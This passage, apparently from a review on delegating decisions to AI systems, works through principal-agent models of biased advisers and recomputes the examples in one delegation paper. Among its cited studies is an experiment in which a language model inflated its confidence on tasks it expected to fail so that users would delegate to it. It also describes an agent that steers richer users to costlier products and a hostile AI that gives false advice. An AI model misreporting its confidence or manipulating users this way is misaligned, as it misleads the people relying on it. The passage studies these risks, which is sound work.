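The scoring may be unreliable too. Many benchmarks use one AI model to judge another's answers. In one case Patel and colleagues describe, agreement with the AI judge was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while agreement among human experts was between 0.74 and 0.82.

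A principal can allow for these problems by giving each test answer less weight than an answer from real use, just as a forgetting factor reduces the weight of old feedback. Suppose an AI system got 450 of 500 test questions right, but only 15 of its first 20 real cases. The table shows its expected accuracy, starting from a uniform prior.

| Weight of each test answer | Test record counts as | Expected accuracy in use |
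|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 out of 500 | 89.3% |
| 1/5 | 90 out of 100 | 86.9% |
| 1/50 | 9 out of 10 | 78.1% |

A principal who is right 80% of the time should delegate with either of the higher weights but not with the lowest. The evidence so far doesn't support any general figure for the weight. The best estimates come from similar systems with both test results and results in use. Success rates on long tasks raise further problems, because one early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

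*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) uses automated driving to show that records from real use may not answer questions about how capable a system is, especially as users and conditions change. If nobody plans the data collection with those questions in mind, it may be impossible to answer them later. A principal who wants to know how an assistant performs on rare, high-stakes cases should therefore decide before delegating how to identify those cases and who will check the answers.

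## Assistants whose aims differ from yours

So far the assistant has wanted what the principal wants. But a salesperson who advises on the size of an order may earn commission on it, and a division manager may want a larger budget than the company would choose. Such people often know far more than the principal, so the principal can still do better by letting them decide. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, mostly for decisions about an amount rather than yes-or-no decisions.

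### Bias against information

A shopkeeper is deciding how many crates of fruit to order. If θ is the right number and *a* is the number ordered, the loss in the standard model is (*a* − θ)², so an error of two crates causes four times the loss of an error of one.

A shopkeeper who decides alone should order their mean estimate of θ. The expected loss is then the variance of θ around that estimate, *v*. The assistant has a better estimate, whose error averages zero and has variance *e*, but wants *b* crates more than the shopkeeper does and orders accordingly. Economists call *b* the assistant's *bias*. The expected loss from delegating is the mean of (error + *b*)², which equals *b*² + *e* because the error averages zero. Delegating is therefore better than deciding alone when

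*b*² + *e* < *v*.

Suppose *v* is 9, so the shopkeeper's estimate is typically off by about three crates, and *e* is 1. Delegating is then worthwhile if the assistant's bias is below √8, or about 2.8 crates. Small biases do little harm. For example, a bias of one crate adds only 1 to the loss.

The shopkeeper often doesn't know the assistant's bias. Suppose the assistant is equally likely to want two crates too many, to earn commission, or two too few, to avoid unloading them. The mean bias is zero, but the expected loss is 4 + 1 = 5 in both cases. If the bias is plus or minus three crates, the mean is still zero but the expected loss is 9 + 1 = 10, and the shopkeeper should decide alone. The expected loss depends on the mean of the squared bias, which equals the square of the mean bias plus the variance of the bias. Uncertainty about the assistant's aims therefore raises the expected loss,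 even if the principal expects no bias on average.

Consulting the assistant instead of delegating can reduce the loss in some of these cases. If the shopkeeper knows the bias and the assistant states the order it would like, the shopkeeper can subtract *b* and reduce the loss to 1. If the shopkeeper knows only that the bias is plus or minus three, they can move their own estimate 9/19 of the way towards the assistant's figure. As long as the assistant's error and bias are unrelated to the right number, this gives a loss of 90/19, or 4.7, about half the loss from either delegating or deciding alone.

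These figures assume that the assistant states the same number whatever the shopkeeper does with it. But a salesperson who expects the shopkeeper to subtract three crates can ask for three more.

### Strategic advice

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, show that an assistant who anticipates the principal's response in effect reveals only which of several intervals contains the true figure.

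Suppose a company must set a division's budget. The right figure is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 (in millions of dollars), the division's manager knows it exactly, and the manager wants *b* more. The simplest informative report is "low" or "high", with a dividing line at *x*. On hearing "low", the company's best choice is the middle of the lower interval, *x*/2. On hearing "high", it is (1 + *x*)/2. A manager whose division needs exactly *x* must be indifferent between the two reports, so the budget this manager wants must lie halfway between the two budgets on offer:

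*x* + *b* = *x*/2 + 1/4, which gives *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

The dividing line is above zero only if *b* is less than 0.25. With a larger bias, the manager would say "high" whatever the division needed, and the company would learn nothing.

At a bias of 0.2, the dividing line between "low" and "high" is 0.1. The company sets a budget of 0.05 after "low" and 0.55 after "high", and it hears "high" 90% of the time. An interval of width *w* contributes *w*³/12 to the expected loss, so the total is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12 = 0.061. Deciding alone, the company would set a budget of 0.5 and expect a loss of 1/12, or 0.083. If it delegates, the manager always overspends by 0.2, for a loss of 0.2² = 0.040.

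Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that a principal should delegate to a better-informed assistant rather than ask for advice, unless the conflict of aims is too large relative to the principal's own uncertainty. In the budget example, the limit is easy to find. With *N* intervals, the expected loss from talk is

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

Subtracting the loss from delegation, *b*², from the loss from talk leaves 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 4)/3. This is positive whenever *N* is at least 2, so delegation has a smaller loss than any informative conversation. Once the bias *b* reaches 0.25, talk is no better than deciding alone, but delegation remains better than both until *b* reaches about 0.289, where *b*² = 1/12.

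This reverses the earlier result that consulting is always at least as good as delegating. Good's theorem treats the assistant's opinion as fixed, but here the manager reveals less when consulted because the company will use the information to cut the budget. If the company promises not to interfere, it benefits from everything the manager knows.

Dessein finds that a principal who keeps a right of veto is usually worse off than one who gives it up, unless the conflict is extreme. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* finds that, for some levels of bias, taking advice through a third party is better than delegating. In its model, a minister hears from a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias. The senior official blurs the reports, which gives the junior less reason to distort them.

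The advantage of delegation also depends on having many amounts to choose from. If there are only two options, a principal who follows the assistant's recommendation gets the same result as one who delegates.

### Limited discretion

A company can also let the manager choose within limits. Economists trace the study of such limits to Bengt Holmström, whose early papers include *On The Theory of Delegation*. If the manager always wants to spend too much, the natural limit is a cap on spending.

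The best cap equals the average right budget in the cases where the cap restricts the manager. With a cap of *c*, the manager wants more than the cap whenever the right budget is above *c* − *b*. The figures between *c* − *b* and 1 average (1 + *c* − *b*)/2, and setting this equal to *c* gives *c* = 1 − *b*.

At a bias of 0.2, the best cap is therefore 0.8. If the right budget is below 0.6, the manager overspends by 0.2. This contributes 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024 to the loss. If the right budget is higher, the division gets 0.8, the middle of the interval from 0.6 to 1. This contributes 0.4³/12 = 0.005, so the total loss is 0.029.

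| Arrangement at a bias of 0.2 | Budget | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation with the best cap | Right budget plus 0.2, up to 0.8 | 0.029 |
| Full delegation | Right budget plus 0.2 | 0.040 |
| Strategic advice | 0.05 or 0.55 | 0.061 |
| Deciding alone | 0.5 | 0.083 |

The expected loss with the best cap is *b*² − 4*b*³/3, which is lower than the loss from deciding alone whenever the bias is below 0.5. At a bias of 0.5, the best cap is so tight that the manager always spends 0.5, the amount the company would have chosen alone.

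In this uniform case, no more elaborate set of rules beats the cap, but that result depends on how likely each state is. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives a counterexample with a bias of 0.1. In the terms used here, the right budget is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability, so the manager wants 0.5 or 1. If the company permits only 0.4 and 0.9, the manager picks whichever is nearer to the budget they want, which is always the right one, so the loss is zero. The best cap, 0.9, lets the manager spend 0.5 when 0.4 would be right, for an expected loss of 0.005. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that a single unbroken range is optimal when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

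Some principals can't promise to accept whatever the assistant chooses, but can rule out certain decisions in advance. *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2013) shows that this improves the assistant's advice and can even beat full delegation. In the budget example, suppose the company rules out every budget except 0.29 and 0.71, then asks the manager for advice. The manager recommends the lower budget when the right figure is below 0.3, and the company has no reason to overrule either recommendation. The expected loss is 0.039, slightly below the 0.040 from full delegation. Both permitted budgets are higher than the company would choose after hearing the advice, which makes the manager willing to recommend the lower one more often.

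A principal delegating several decisions can link them. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) finds that linking them is valuable however large the bias. Suppose the manager oversees two projects with unrelated needs and wants *b* more for each. The company can fix the total at 1 and let the manager divide it. Wanting more for both projects doesn't affect how the manager splits a fixed total, so the expected loss per project is 1/24 (about 0.042) whatever the bias. This is half the loss from deciding alone and, when the bias is above 0.25, also lower than the loss from capping each project separately.

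### Limits when the bias is unknown

Caps are also useful when the principal doesn't know the bias. Suppose the manager is equally likely to have no bias or a bias of 0.4. Full delegation has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.080, barely better than deciding alone. The best cap is 1 minus the square root of the mean squared bias, or 1 − √0.08 = 0.72. This formula holds as long as the cap is higher than the largest possible bias. This cap reduces the expected loss to 0.044. It sometimes leaves an unbiased manager with too little, but it prevents the worst overspending by a biased one.

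If the company knows the bias is 0.2 but not its direction, it can set a floor of 0.2 and a ceiling of 0.8. A manager who wants to overspend never wants less than 0.2, so the floor has no effect on them, and the ceiling has no effect on a manager who wants to underspend. The expected loss is 0.029, the same as if the company knew the direction.

*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a principal who has no idea how likely each state is and wants to minimise the expected loss in the worst one. With fixed limits, the lowest achievable worst-case loss is *b*² or 1/4, whichever is smaller, where *b* is the assistant's bias. A cap no longer helps, because in some states it doesn't restrict the assistant, who then imposes the full bias. The principal should therefore delegate fully if the bias is at most 0.5 and otherwise decide alone.

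Choosing the limits at random does better. Suppose the bias is 0.5, and the principal fixes the budget at 0.25 with probability 1/3 and otherwise lets the assistant choose any budget between 0.5 and 1. The first rule works well when the right budget is low and the second when it is high, so the expected loss in the worst state falls from 0.25 to 0.19. The best random rule, which reduces this loss to 0.17, always offers one low default, never permits amounts just above it, and varies the limits on higher amounts at random. This rule remains optimal if the principal knows only an upper bound on the bias. At a bias of 0.2, however, it reduces the worst-case loss only from 0.0400 to 0.0393, which is hardly worth the extra effort.

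Jia considers a principal who knows the mean of the state but nothing else about its distribution. The best rule is then to draw a cap at random, tell the assistant what it is and allow any choice below it. Jia and He et al. both assume that the principal can commit to choosing a rule at random, which few real organisations do.

### Authority and effort

All these models assume the assistant already has the information. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) examines how the right to decide affects the effort people put into gathering information.

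Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A manager can have formal authority without real authority. If a subordinate suggests a project and the manager knows nothing about the alternatives, the manager's best choice is to approve it, because picking another project blindly could be much worse. An overloaded manager therefore approves many projects that a better-informed one would reject. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI systems, arguing that a system that proposes the options and describes the trade-offs between them can gain real authority even if managers keep the final sign-off.

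A principal who hands over formal authority loses some control, since the subordinate picks their own favourite project. But the subordinate also works harder, because people have less to gain by investigating when their manager often overrules them.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) replaces the manager's investigation with an AI system. With probability *E*, the system identifies the project that is best for the organisation. An employee can also investigate, and chooses how much effort to put in. Only the employee is misaligned, because the AI system recommends the organisation's best project whenever it identifies it.

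Suppose the best project is worth 100 to the organisation and the employee's favourite is worth 80. On the employee's own scale, their favourite is worth 1, and the effort needed to find it with probability *e* reduces their reward by *e*²/2. If the AI system's choice takes priority, the employee's findings matter only when the system has no answer, which happens with probability 1 − *E*. The employee's best choice is therefore *e* = 1 − *E*, and the organisation expects 100*E* + 80(1 − *E*)².

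| Chance that the AI system finds the best project | Chance that the employee finds their favourite | Organisation's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 80 |
| 37.5% | 62.5% | 69 |
| 50% | 50% | 70 |
| 75% | 25% | 80 |
| 90% | 10% | 91 |

An AI system that is right half the time lowers the payoff from 80 to 70, though it would have raised it to 90 if the employee had kept working as hard as before. Every improvement in the system makes the organisation worse off until the system's success rate reaches 37.5%, and the organisation does better with no system unless the rate exceeds 75%. A system can lower the payoff even when aims don't differ. If the employee's favourite project were also worth 100, a system that is right half the time would lower the payoff from 100 to 75.

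Giving the employee the final say can recover part of the loss. Suppose the employee values the organisation's preferred project half as much as their own favourite. With the final say, the employee raises their chance of success from 50% to 75%, because the AI system can no longer overrule them. The organisation's expected payoff is then 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 100 = 72.5, compared with 70 if the system takes priority. But if the system finds the best project 90% of the time, giving the employee the final say would lower the payoff from 91 to 84.5, so the system's choice should take priority.

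In this version of the model, a weak AI system lowers the payoff only if the employee alone would achieve more than half of the best possible result. For example, an employee who would find their favourite project only half the time achieves a payoff of 40 alone, and a system that is right half the time raises it to 60. The model assumes that the organisation can't reward effort directly. Only experiments can measure how much effort people actually withdraw.

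Athey and colleagues also describe "antagonistic" AI, which makes recommendations the employee dislikes so that the employee will work harder to avoid them. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) gives an example from hiring. Managers who prefer applicants like themselves might read every application more carefully if an unbiased system recommended other people, because they would need arguments for their own candidates. The biased managers would still be in charge, but they might stop trying if the system could overrule them.

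Other models reach mixed conclusions about whether delegation produces useful information. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, Deimen and Szalay (2016) let an expert choose what to learn. An expert who will make the decision learns only what serves their own interests, while one who has to persuade the principal also learns what matters to the principal. This favors keeping the decision and asking for advice, contrary to Dessein's result. Ball and Gao (2024) show that forbidding some middling choices can motivate an assistant to investigate, because an uninformed assistant would like to make those choices. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) finds that a principal may gain by choosing an assistant who is less sure than the principal about which option is best, since such an assistant considers more options worth investigating.

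### How well the models fit AI systems

Herrmann and colleagues prove that delegating every possible decision requires almost perfectly matching aims. They also object that the models of Aghion and Tirole and of Dessein assume the principal knows the assistant's bias, which is unrealistic for AI systems. But the squared-error model doesn't need a known bias. If a principal can compare a system's past choices with what later proved right, the system's average squared error is an estimate of *b*² + *e*, which the principal can compare with their own average squared error. The principal needs to separate *b*² from *e* only to correct the system's figures or set a cap. The estimate is reliable only if the system's bias stays the same in use.

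Bias can also differ between users of the same system. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) splits the expected loss from delegating to a generative AI system into two parts. One part comes from the gap between the system's choices and what would suit the average person. The other comes from the system's failure to adapt to the individual, and it grows with the square of the distance between that person's tastes and the average. If the system adjusts for half of this distance, the second part of the loss is 1 for someone 2 units from the average and 4 for someone 4 units away. People with unusual preferences therefore have less reason to delegate, even to a system that works well for most users.

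Some of this misalignment may come from the principal's instructions. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares ways of conveying preferences to AI agents, and cites evidence that people vary widely in how well they can state what they want. But giving the agent more information about the user doesn't always help. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes a personal AI agent that infers its user's wealth from private information and, without being asked, recommends more expensive products to richer users. The paper treats the agent as a function from inputs to outputs and assumes nothing about its intentions. A principal could test for this bias by submitting the same request with different financial details.

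If a system's bias is fixed, there is little reason to delegate to the system instead of consulting it. When a system always suggests a budget 0.2 too high, however the company responds, the company can subtract 0.2 and lose nothing. Dessein's result applies only if the system's reports change when principals start to discount them. That could happen through a deliberate strategy, or because developers train the system to produce answers that lead users to rely on it.

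*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an AI system that earns a fee whenever a user delegates to it. Before each task, the system reports high or low confidence, and the user either delegates the task or does it themselves. Suppose a completed task is worth 100, doing it oneself takes effort worth 40, and the fee is 10. Delegating is then worthwhile if the system's chance of success exceeds 70%. Suppose also that half of all tasks are easy for the system, with a 90% chance of success, and the rest are hard, with a 30% chance.

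If all the systems report honestly, the user delegates the easy tasks and does the hard ones, for an average payoff of 70, compared with 60 for doing everything alone. Now suppose that half of the systems on the market always report high confidence and the user can't tell which. Two thirds of high-confidence reports then concern easy tasks, so the chance of success after such a report is exactly 70%. At that rate, delegating is no better than doing the task alone, and if the dishonest share were any larger, the user should never delegate.

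Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium, meaning a system that cares only about its fees would depart from it. If users believed that every report was honest, they would blame failures on bad luck, so the system could exaggerate its confidence without damaging its reputation. A system can also have a reason to understate its confidence, because a user who doesn't delegate never sees it fail.

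They then put a large language model in the system's place and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculated that its reports would eliminate 68% of the gains from delegation. A user who understood how the model reports could recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports no longer contained the information needed to recover the rest. The model still exaggerated less than the theory predicts in cases where full exaggeration would be its best strategy. The experiment gave the model an incentive to seek delegation, so it is evidence of how a model responds to that incentive, not of how often commercial systems have it.

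Limiting what a system can affect offers some protection even if its aims are completely opposed to the principal's. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers an AI system that recommends which patients to treat and may want to help or to harm. Treating a patient who needs it gains 1, treating one who doesn't loses 1, and leaving a patient untreated gains 0. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment. Without further information, the best policy is to treat nobody, which is worth 0.

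The designer can give the system an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and a helpful system identifies it, for a payoff of 0.4 per patient. At worst, a hostile system falsely reports that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody else does. This matches the known overall rate of 40%, so the designer can't detect the error and treats the 60% who don't need treatment, for a payoff of −0.6.

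A less informative attribute reduces the danger. If it separates just under 20% of patients from the rest, a hostile system can't make a convincing case for treating the larger group, because even if everyone who needed treatment were in that group, they would make up less than half of it. The payoff is then about 0.2 at best and −0.2 at worst. A designer who gives the best case a weight of 60% and the worst case 40% expects a payoff of 0 from the more informative attribute and 0.04 from the less informative one. The more informative attribute is better if the weight on the best case is above two thirds, and giving the system no information is best if that weight is below one half.

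## Uncertain beliefs, aims and reach in one calculation

The models of misaligned assistants discussed so far each cover one kind of decision, such as setting a budget. A general-purpose AI system can make many kinds of decision, and the principal may be unsure what it believes, what it pursues and what situations it will get into. Herrmann and colleagues combine these three uncertainties in one framework. They distinguish *universal delegation*, where the principal would hand over any decision, from *context-specific delegation*, where the principal hands over only certain kinds of decision, or expects to gain on average over the decisions likely to come up.

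### Why universal delegation requires near-agreement

In this framework, each state of the world specifies the facts, the assistant's credences and the value the assistant puts on each outcome. The credences and values make up the assistant's *profile*, and the principal has a credence in each profile the assistant might have.

The main theorem states that a principal would delegate every decision if and only if the following holds for every possible profile and any two options *a* and *b*:

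if *C*(*a* | profile) > *C*(*b* | profile), then *A*(*a*) > *A*(*b*).

Here *C*(*a* | profile) is the expected value the principal would assign to option *a* after learning the profile, and *A*(*a*) is the expected value the assistant assigns to it, each by their own standards. So the assistant must share every preference the principal would have after learning what the assistant believes and wants. The theorem rests on five assumptions.

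- Both parties maximise expected value, and the number of states is finite.
- The assistant is certain of its own profile, a condition the paper calls *clarity*.
- The options are *rich*. For any two options and any condition, a third option matches the first if the condition holds and the second if it doesn't.
- There are two outcomes, one of which the principal strictly prefers, and an option that guarantees each of them.
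- When the assistant is indifferent between two options, the principal thinks it might choose either.

If the condition holds, the assistant always picks an option that the principal would also consider best after learning the profile, so delegating can't lower the principal's expected payoff. Reflection is sufficient for delegation for the same reason.

If the condition fails, even through a single disagreement in an unlikely profile, someone can construct a decision that the principal should not delegate. Suppose the principal has a credence of 10% that a purchasing assistant earns commission. On learning that it does, the principal would expect to lose 30 by buying a certain printer instead of nothing, but the assistant would buy it. The assistant must now choose between buying nothing and signing a contract to buy the printer only if the assistant earns commission. An assistant that earns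 commission knows this and signs, while for any other assistant both options mean buying nothing. The principal therefore expects to lose 0.1 × 30 = 3 by delegating.

How close the agreement must be depends on the outcomes available. An assistant who values everything twice as highly as the principal makes the same choices, but one with a different attitude to risk can choose differently. Given a choice between 4 for certain and an even chance of 9 or nothing, a principal who values money in proportion to its amount prefers the gamble, which is worth 4.5 on average. An assistant who values money by its square root prefers the certain 4, because √4 = 2 and half of √9 is 1.5.

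Beliefs must also nearly match. If the assistant considers one event more probable than another, the principal must consider it at least as probable after learning the profile. This is enough when every decision is about which event to bet on for the same prize, but not when prizes can be of any size. Suppose the assistant gives an event a probability of 0.7, and the principal would give it 0.6 after learning this. A gamble that gains 1 if the event happens and loses 1.8 otherwise has an expected value of 0.16 by the assistant's probability and −0.12 by the principal's.

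The theorem covers only assistants that meet the clarity assumption. The assistant in the machine example was unsure of its own credences, yet the principal could delegate every decision to it. Herrmann and colleagues open with an assistant of the same kind, which also fails the assumption they later make. The theorem is therefore closer to an extension of Reflection than of total trust, and it does not establish how much misalignment a principal could accept in an assistant that is unsure of its own beliefs or aims.

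The first assumption is also unrealistic for current AI systems, whose preferences may be inconsistent or change with context. The paper argues that its result is a lower bound on the difficulty, because if delegating everything requires near-agreement even with a rational and transparent assistant, delegating to an opaque one can only be harder. But, as with total trust, the requirement is strict mainly because it covers every possible decision, including contrived ones like the printer contract.

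### What a limited class of decisions requires

The underconfident forecaster described earlier, who says 0.6 when rain is certain and 0.4 when it is impossible, comes from the same paper. Suppose a principal with a credence of 0.5 in rain must decide only whether to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price nobody knows in advance. The forecaster always buys below 40 cents and never buys above 60 cents, just as the principal would alone. Between those prices, the forecaster buys only when it will rain. Delegating is therefore at least as good as deciding alone at every price. If all prices from 0 to $1 are equally likely, delegating earns an average of 17 cents, compared with 12.5 cents for deciding alone.

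The principal would still disagree with some of the forecaster's choices, such as declining a 90-cent ticket when rain is certain. The theorem rules out such disagreements only when the principal delegates every decision.

Limiting the class of delegated decisions can also make differences in aims harmless. Suppose another assistant knows whether it will rain but receives 10 cents from the seller for each ticket it buys. If prices always lie between 20 and 80 cents, the commission doesn't change its choices. It buys when it will rain and declines when it won't, because 10 cents never covers the price of a losing ticket. With prices spread evenly over that range, delegating earns the principal 25 cents on average, compared with 7.5 for deciding alone. But the same assistant would pay 5 cents for a ticket that could not win, so the principal should not give it authority over every purchase.

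In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, Xu (2024) studies a principal who faces a decision with two options. The principal designs a prediction algorithm, then either acts on its output or delegates to someone with private information. Delegation is optimal if and only if the principal would make the same choice as that person after seeing their information. The condition again requires agreement after learning what the assistant knows, but only about the one decision at hand.

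Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* similarly distinguishes two ways of using AI systems in practice: full or nearly full deference, and task-by-task deference. In task-by-task deference, people rely completely on AI systems for some tasks and keep safeguards or avoid full trust on others. According to the essay, this kind will probably matter well before full or nearly full deference does.

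### Reach and the net score

When principals delegate before they know which decisions will come up, they have to average over the possible ones. This average depends on the assistant's *reach*, meaning the options and decision problems it can access. An assistant such as the automated negotiator mentioned earlier can meet problems that its principal never would, so the principal has to compare the set of problems they would face alone with the set the assistant would face.

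Herrmann and colleagues measure performance on gambles that the decision-maker can accept or decline, where declining pays nothing. They adapt a method from Konek's *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (2023) that penalises two kinds of error: roughly, accepting bad gambles and failing to accept good ones.

- The *loss* is the average amount at stake in mistakes, which means accepting a gamble that loses or declining one that would have won.
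- The *gain* is the average amount won on gambles that the decision-maker accepts and wins.
- The *net score* is the loss minus the gain, so lower is better.

Both averages use the principal's credences about the states and the probability that each gamble comes up. If the principal and the assistant would face the same gambles, the paper recommends delegating when the assistant's loss is no higher than the principal's. If they would face different gambles, the comparison uses net score instead of loss.

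### Why the net score can disagree with expected payoff

The paper doesn't compare its score with plain expected payoff. The comparison here is a separate calculation that uses the paper's definitions and starts with a gamble that wins or loses 10.

| Choice and result | Payoff | Loss | Gain | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a gamble that wins 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Decline a gamble that would have won 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
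| Accept a gamble that loses 10 | −10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Decline a gamble that would have lost 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The net score gives winning gambles twice the weight of losing ones. Declining a winning gamble leaves the principal 10 worse off than accepting it, but lowers the score by 20 because the missed 10 both adds to the loss and reduces the gain. Accepting a losing gamble also leaves the principal 10 worse off than declining it, but lowers the score by only 10.

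This can reverse a decision. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to win 10 or lose 12. The principal alone would decline it, for a payoff of 0 and a net score of 5. An assistant who accepts every gamble has an average payoff of 5 − 6 = −1 and a net score of 6 − 5 = 1. The assistant's net score is lower, and therefore better, so a principal following the rule for different problems would delegate, reducing the average payoff from 0 to −1.

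The loss on its own doesn't have this fault. It equals the payoff from perfect foresight minus the decision-maker's actual payoff. When both parties face the same gambles, perfect foresight would earn them the same amount, so the party with the lower loss always has the higher expected payoff. In the example, the losses are 6 for the assistant and 5 for the principal, which correctly favours keeping the decision. But the loss can't be used to compare them when their gambles differ, because perfect foresight would earn more for the party with better gambles.

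In two of its three examples, the paper also departs from its own definition by counting a loss the decision-maker avoids as a gain. Under this method, the last row of the table has a net score of −10, and losing gambles get double weight. The resulting score ranks choices correctly when both parties face the same gambles, but it can mislead when the gambles differ.

### The paper's examples recomputed

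In the first example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. The principal can open it and receive the contents, or leave it closed and receive nothing. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so the principal alone would always open it. The assistant first learns one amount that the box doesn't contain, but it values every payoff at either 4 more or 3 less than the principal does, with equal probability.

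There are 12 equally likely combinations of contents, information and aims. The assistant opens the box in eight of them, and finds −5 twice, 3 three times and 8 three times. Delegating is therefore worth 23/12, or 1.92, compared with 24/12 for deciding alone. The paper also concludes that the principal should keep the decision, but it exaggerates the margin because its printed gain of 32/12 includes only two of the three 3s and two of the three 8s. With all six included, the gain is 43/12 and the assistant's net score is −1.83 instead of −0.92, compared with −2 for the principal.

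If the assistant had the same information but shared the principal's aims, delegating would earn the principal 2.33, which is 0.33 more than deciding alone. The difference in aims lowers that payoff by 0.42. An assistant that values every payoff at 4 more than the principal does always opens the box, as the principal would, and earns the principal 2. One that values every payoff at 3 less opens the box only after ruling out −5, and earns the principal 1.83. Delegating is therefore no better than deciding alone, whatever the principal's credences about which of the two the assistant is.

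In the second example, the box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225. Opening it is worth −12.5 on average, so a principal deciding alone would leave it closed. The assistant again rules out one amount, but values a gain at its square root and a loss at minus the square root of its size. It charges $50. The paper gives delegating a net score of −700/12 and deciding alone −150/12, and recommends delegating.

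The payoffs support the opposite choice, which is not to delegate. The assistant opens the box in six of the 12 equally likely combinations and finds −400, 25, 100, 100, 225 and 225, a total of 275. Delegating is therefore worth 22.92 on average before the fee. It is worth −27.08 if the assistant charges the fee every time, as the paper's description suggests, and −2.08 if it charges only when it opens the box, as in the paper's detailed outcomes. Leaving the box closed costs nothing, so it is better in both cases. The highest fee worth paying is 22.92 if the assistant always charges it and 45.83 if it charges only when it opens the box.

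The printed score of −700/12 is what the method gives with no fee, which explains the wrong recommendation. The result also depends on how the assistant breaks a tie. After it rules out 100, it values opening the box at exactly zero, and the example assumes it declines. If it opened the box instead, the highest fees worth paying would fall to 10.42 and 13.89.

The assistant's aims expose the principal to the loss of 400, although Herrmann and colleagues say that the assistant's aversion to risk protects the principal from that loss. After ruling out 25, an assistant who valued money as the principal does would expect to lose 25 by opening the box, so it would leave the box closed. This assistant opens it because, under the square root, a loss of 400 counts only twice as much as a gain of 100. An assistant with the principal's own aims would open the box only after ruling out −400, and would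 earn 29.17 before the fee. The misalignment costs 6.25 each time the principal delegates.

In the third example, the principal and the assistant have the same beliefs and aims and differ only in reach. Both open any box with an average payoff of at least zero.

| Box contents, equally likely | Average if opened | Who can get access |
|---|---|---|
| −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Both |
| −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Both |
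| −10, 2, 3 | −1.67, so both leave it closed | Both |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Assistant only |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Assistant only |

If each party is equally likely to meet any box within reach, the principal earns 2/3 = 0.67 per box by deciding alone and 9.5/5 = 1.90 by delegating. The paper's net scores, −0.11 and −1.57, lead to the same choice but give the wrong maximum fee. The paper suggests that the principal would happily pay anything less than the margin between the two options. That margin is 1.46 in net score but only 1.23 in expected payoff, so a principal who paid 1.40 per box would be worse off delegating than deciding alone.

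Herrmann and colleagues published the paper in a conference proceedings in July 2026, seven months after the first version. The score and the figures in all three examples did not change.

### Comparing payoffs across different problems

These corrections leave the paper's main idea intact. A principal should compare the expected payoff of the assistant's choices over the problems the assistant would face with the expected payoff of their own choices over the problems they would face alone. Delegation is worthwhile when

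Σ *C*(profile) × *U*(profile) − *k* > *U*(alone).

*U*(profile) is the principal's average payoff when an assistant with that profile makes the choices, *U*(alone) is the average when the principal makes them, and *k* is the cost of delegating. Each average covers the problems that whoever is choosing would face. If the assistant would handle more problems than the principal in the same period, the principal should compare total payoffs instead.

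Suppose a dealer buys used machines for resale. Half the machines on sale locally would make a profit of 10 and half would lose 10. The dealer judges 70% of them correctly and earns 0.35 × 10 − 0.15 × 10 = 2 per machine considered. An AI purchasing system could judge local machines and also bid at auctions, where 40% of machines would make a profit of 20 and the rest would lose 20. Half the machines it considered would be local and half at auction. The dealer doesn't know how accurate the system is, or whether its supplier has designed it to buy as much as possible.

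| Purchasing system | Dealer's credence | Local | Auction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the dealer's aims, right 90% of the time | 0.48 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Shares the dealer's aims, right 60% of the time | 0.32 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Buys everything | 0.20 | 0 | −4 | −2 |

Delegating is worth 0.48 × 5 + 0.32 × 0.5 − 0.20 × 2 = 2.16 per machine, slightly more than the dealer earns alone. Keeping the system away from auctions would raise this to 2.24. Access to auctions would increase average earnings if the system shares the dealer's aims, but auctions are also where a system that buys everything causes its losses.

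The best choice depends on the dealer's credence that the system shares their aims, which is 80% in the table. If the two levels of accuracy stay in the same proportion, the dealer should decide alone when this credence is below 71%, delegate only local purchases when it is between 71% and 83%, and delegate auctions as well when it is above 83%.

This calculation requires credences in each combination of accuracy and aims, not just separate estimates of the two. Suppose the dealer still has a credence of 60% that the system is accurate and 80% that it shares their aims, but believes that only an accurate system would be designed to buy everything. The credences in the three rows are then 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. Deciding alone and delegating local purchases are each worth 2.00, while delegating everything is worth 1.80. A principal who suspects that the most capable assistants are also the most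 likely to have other aims needs to reflect that in the credences.

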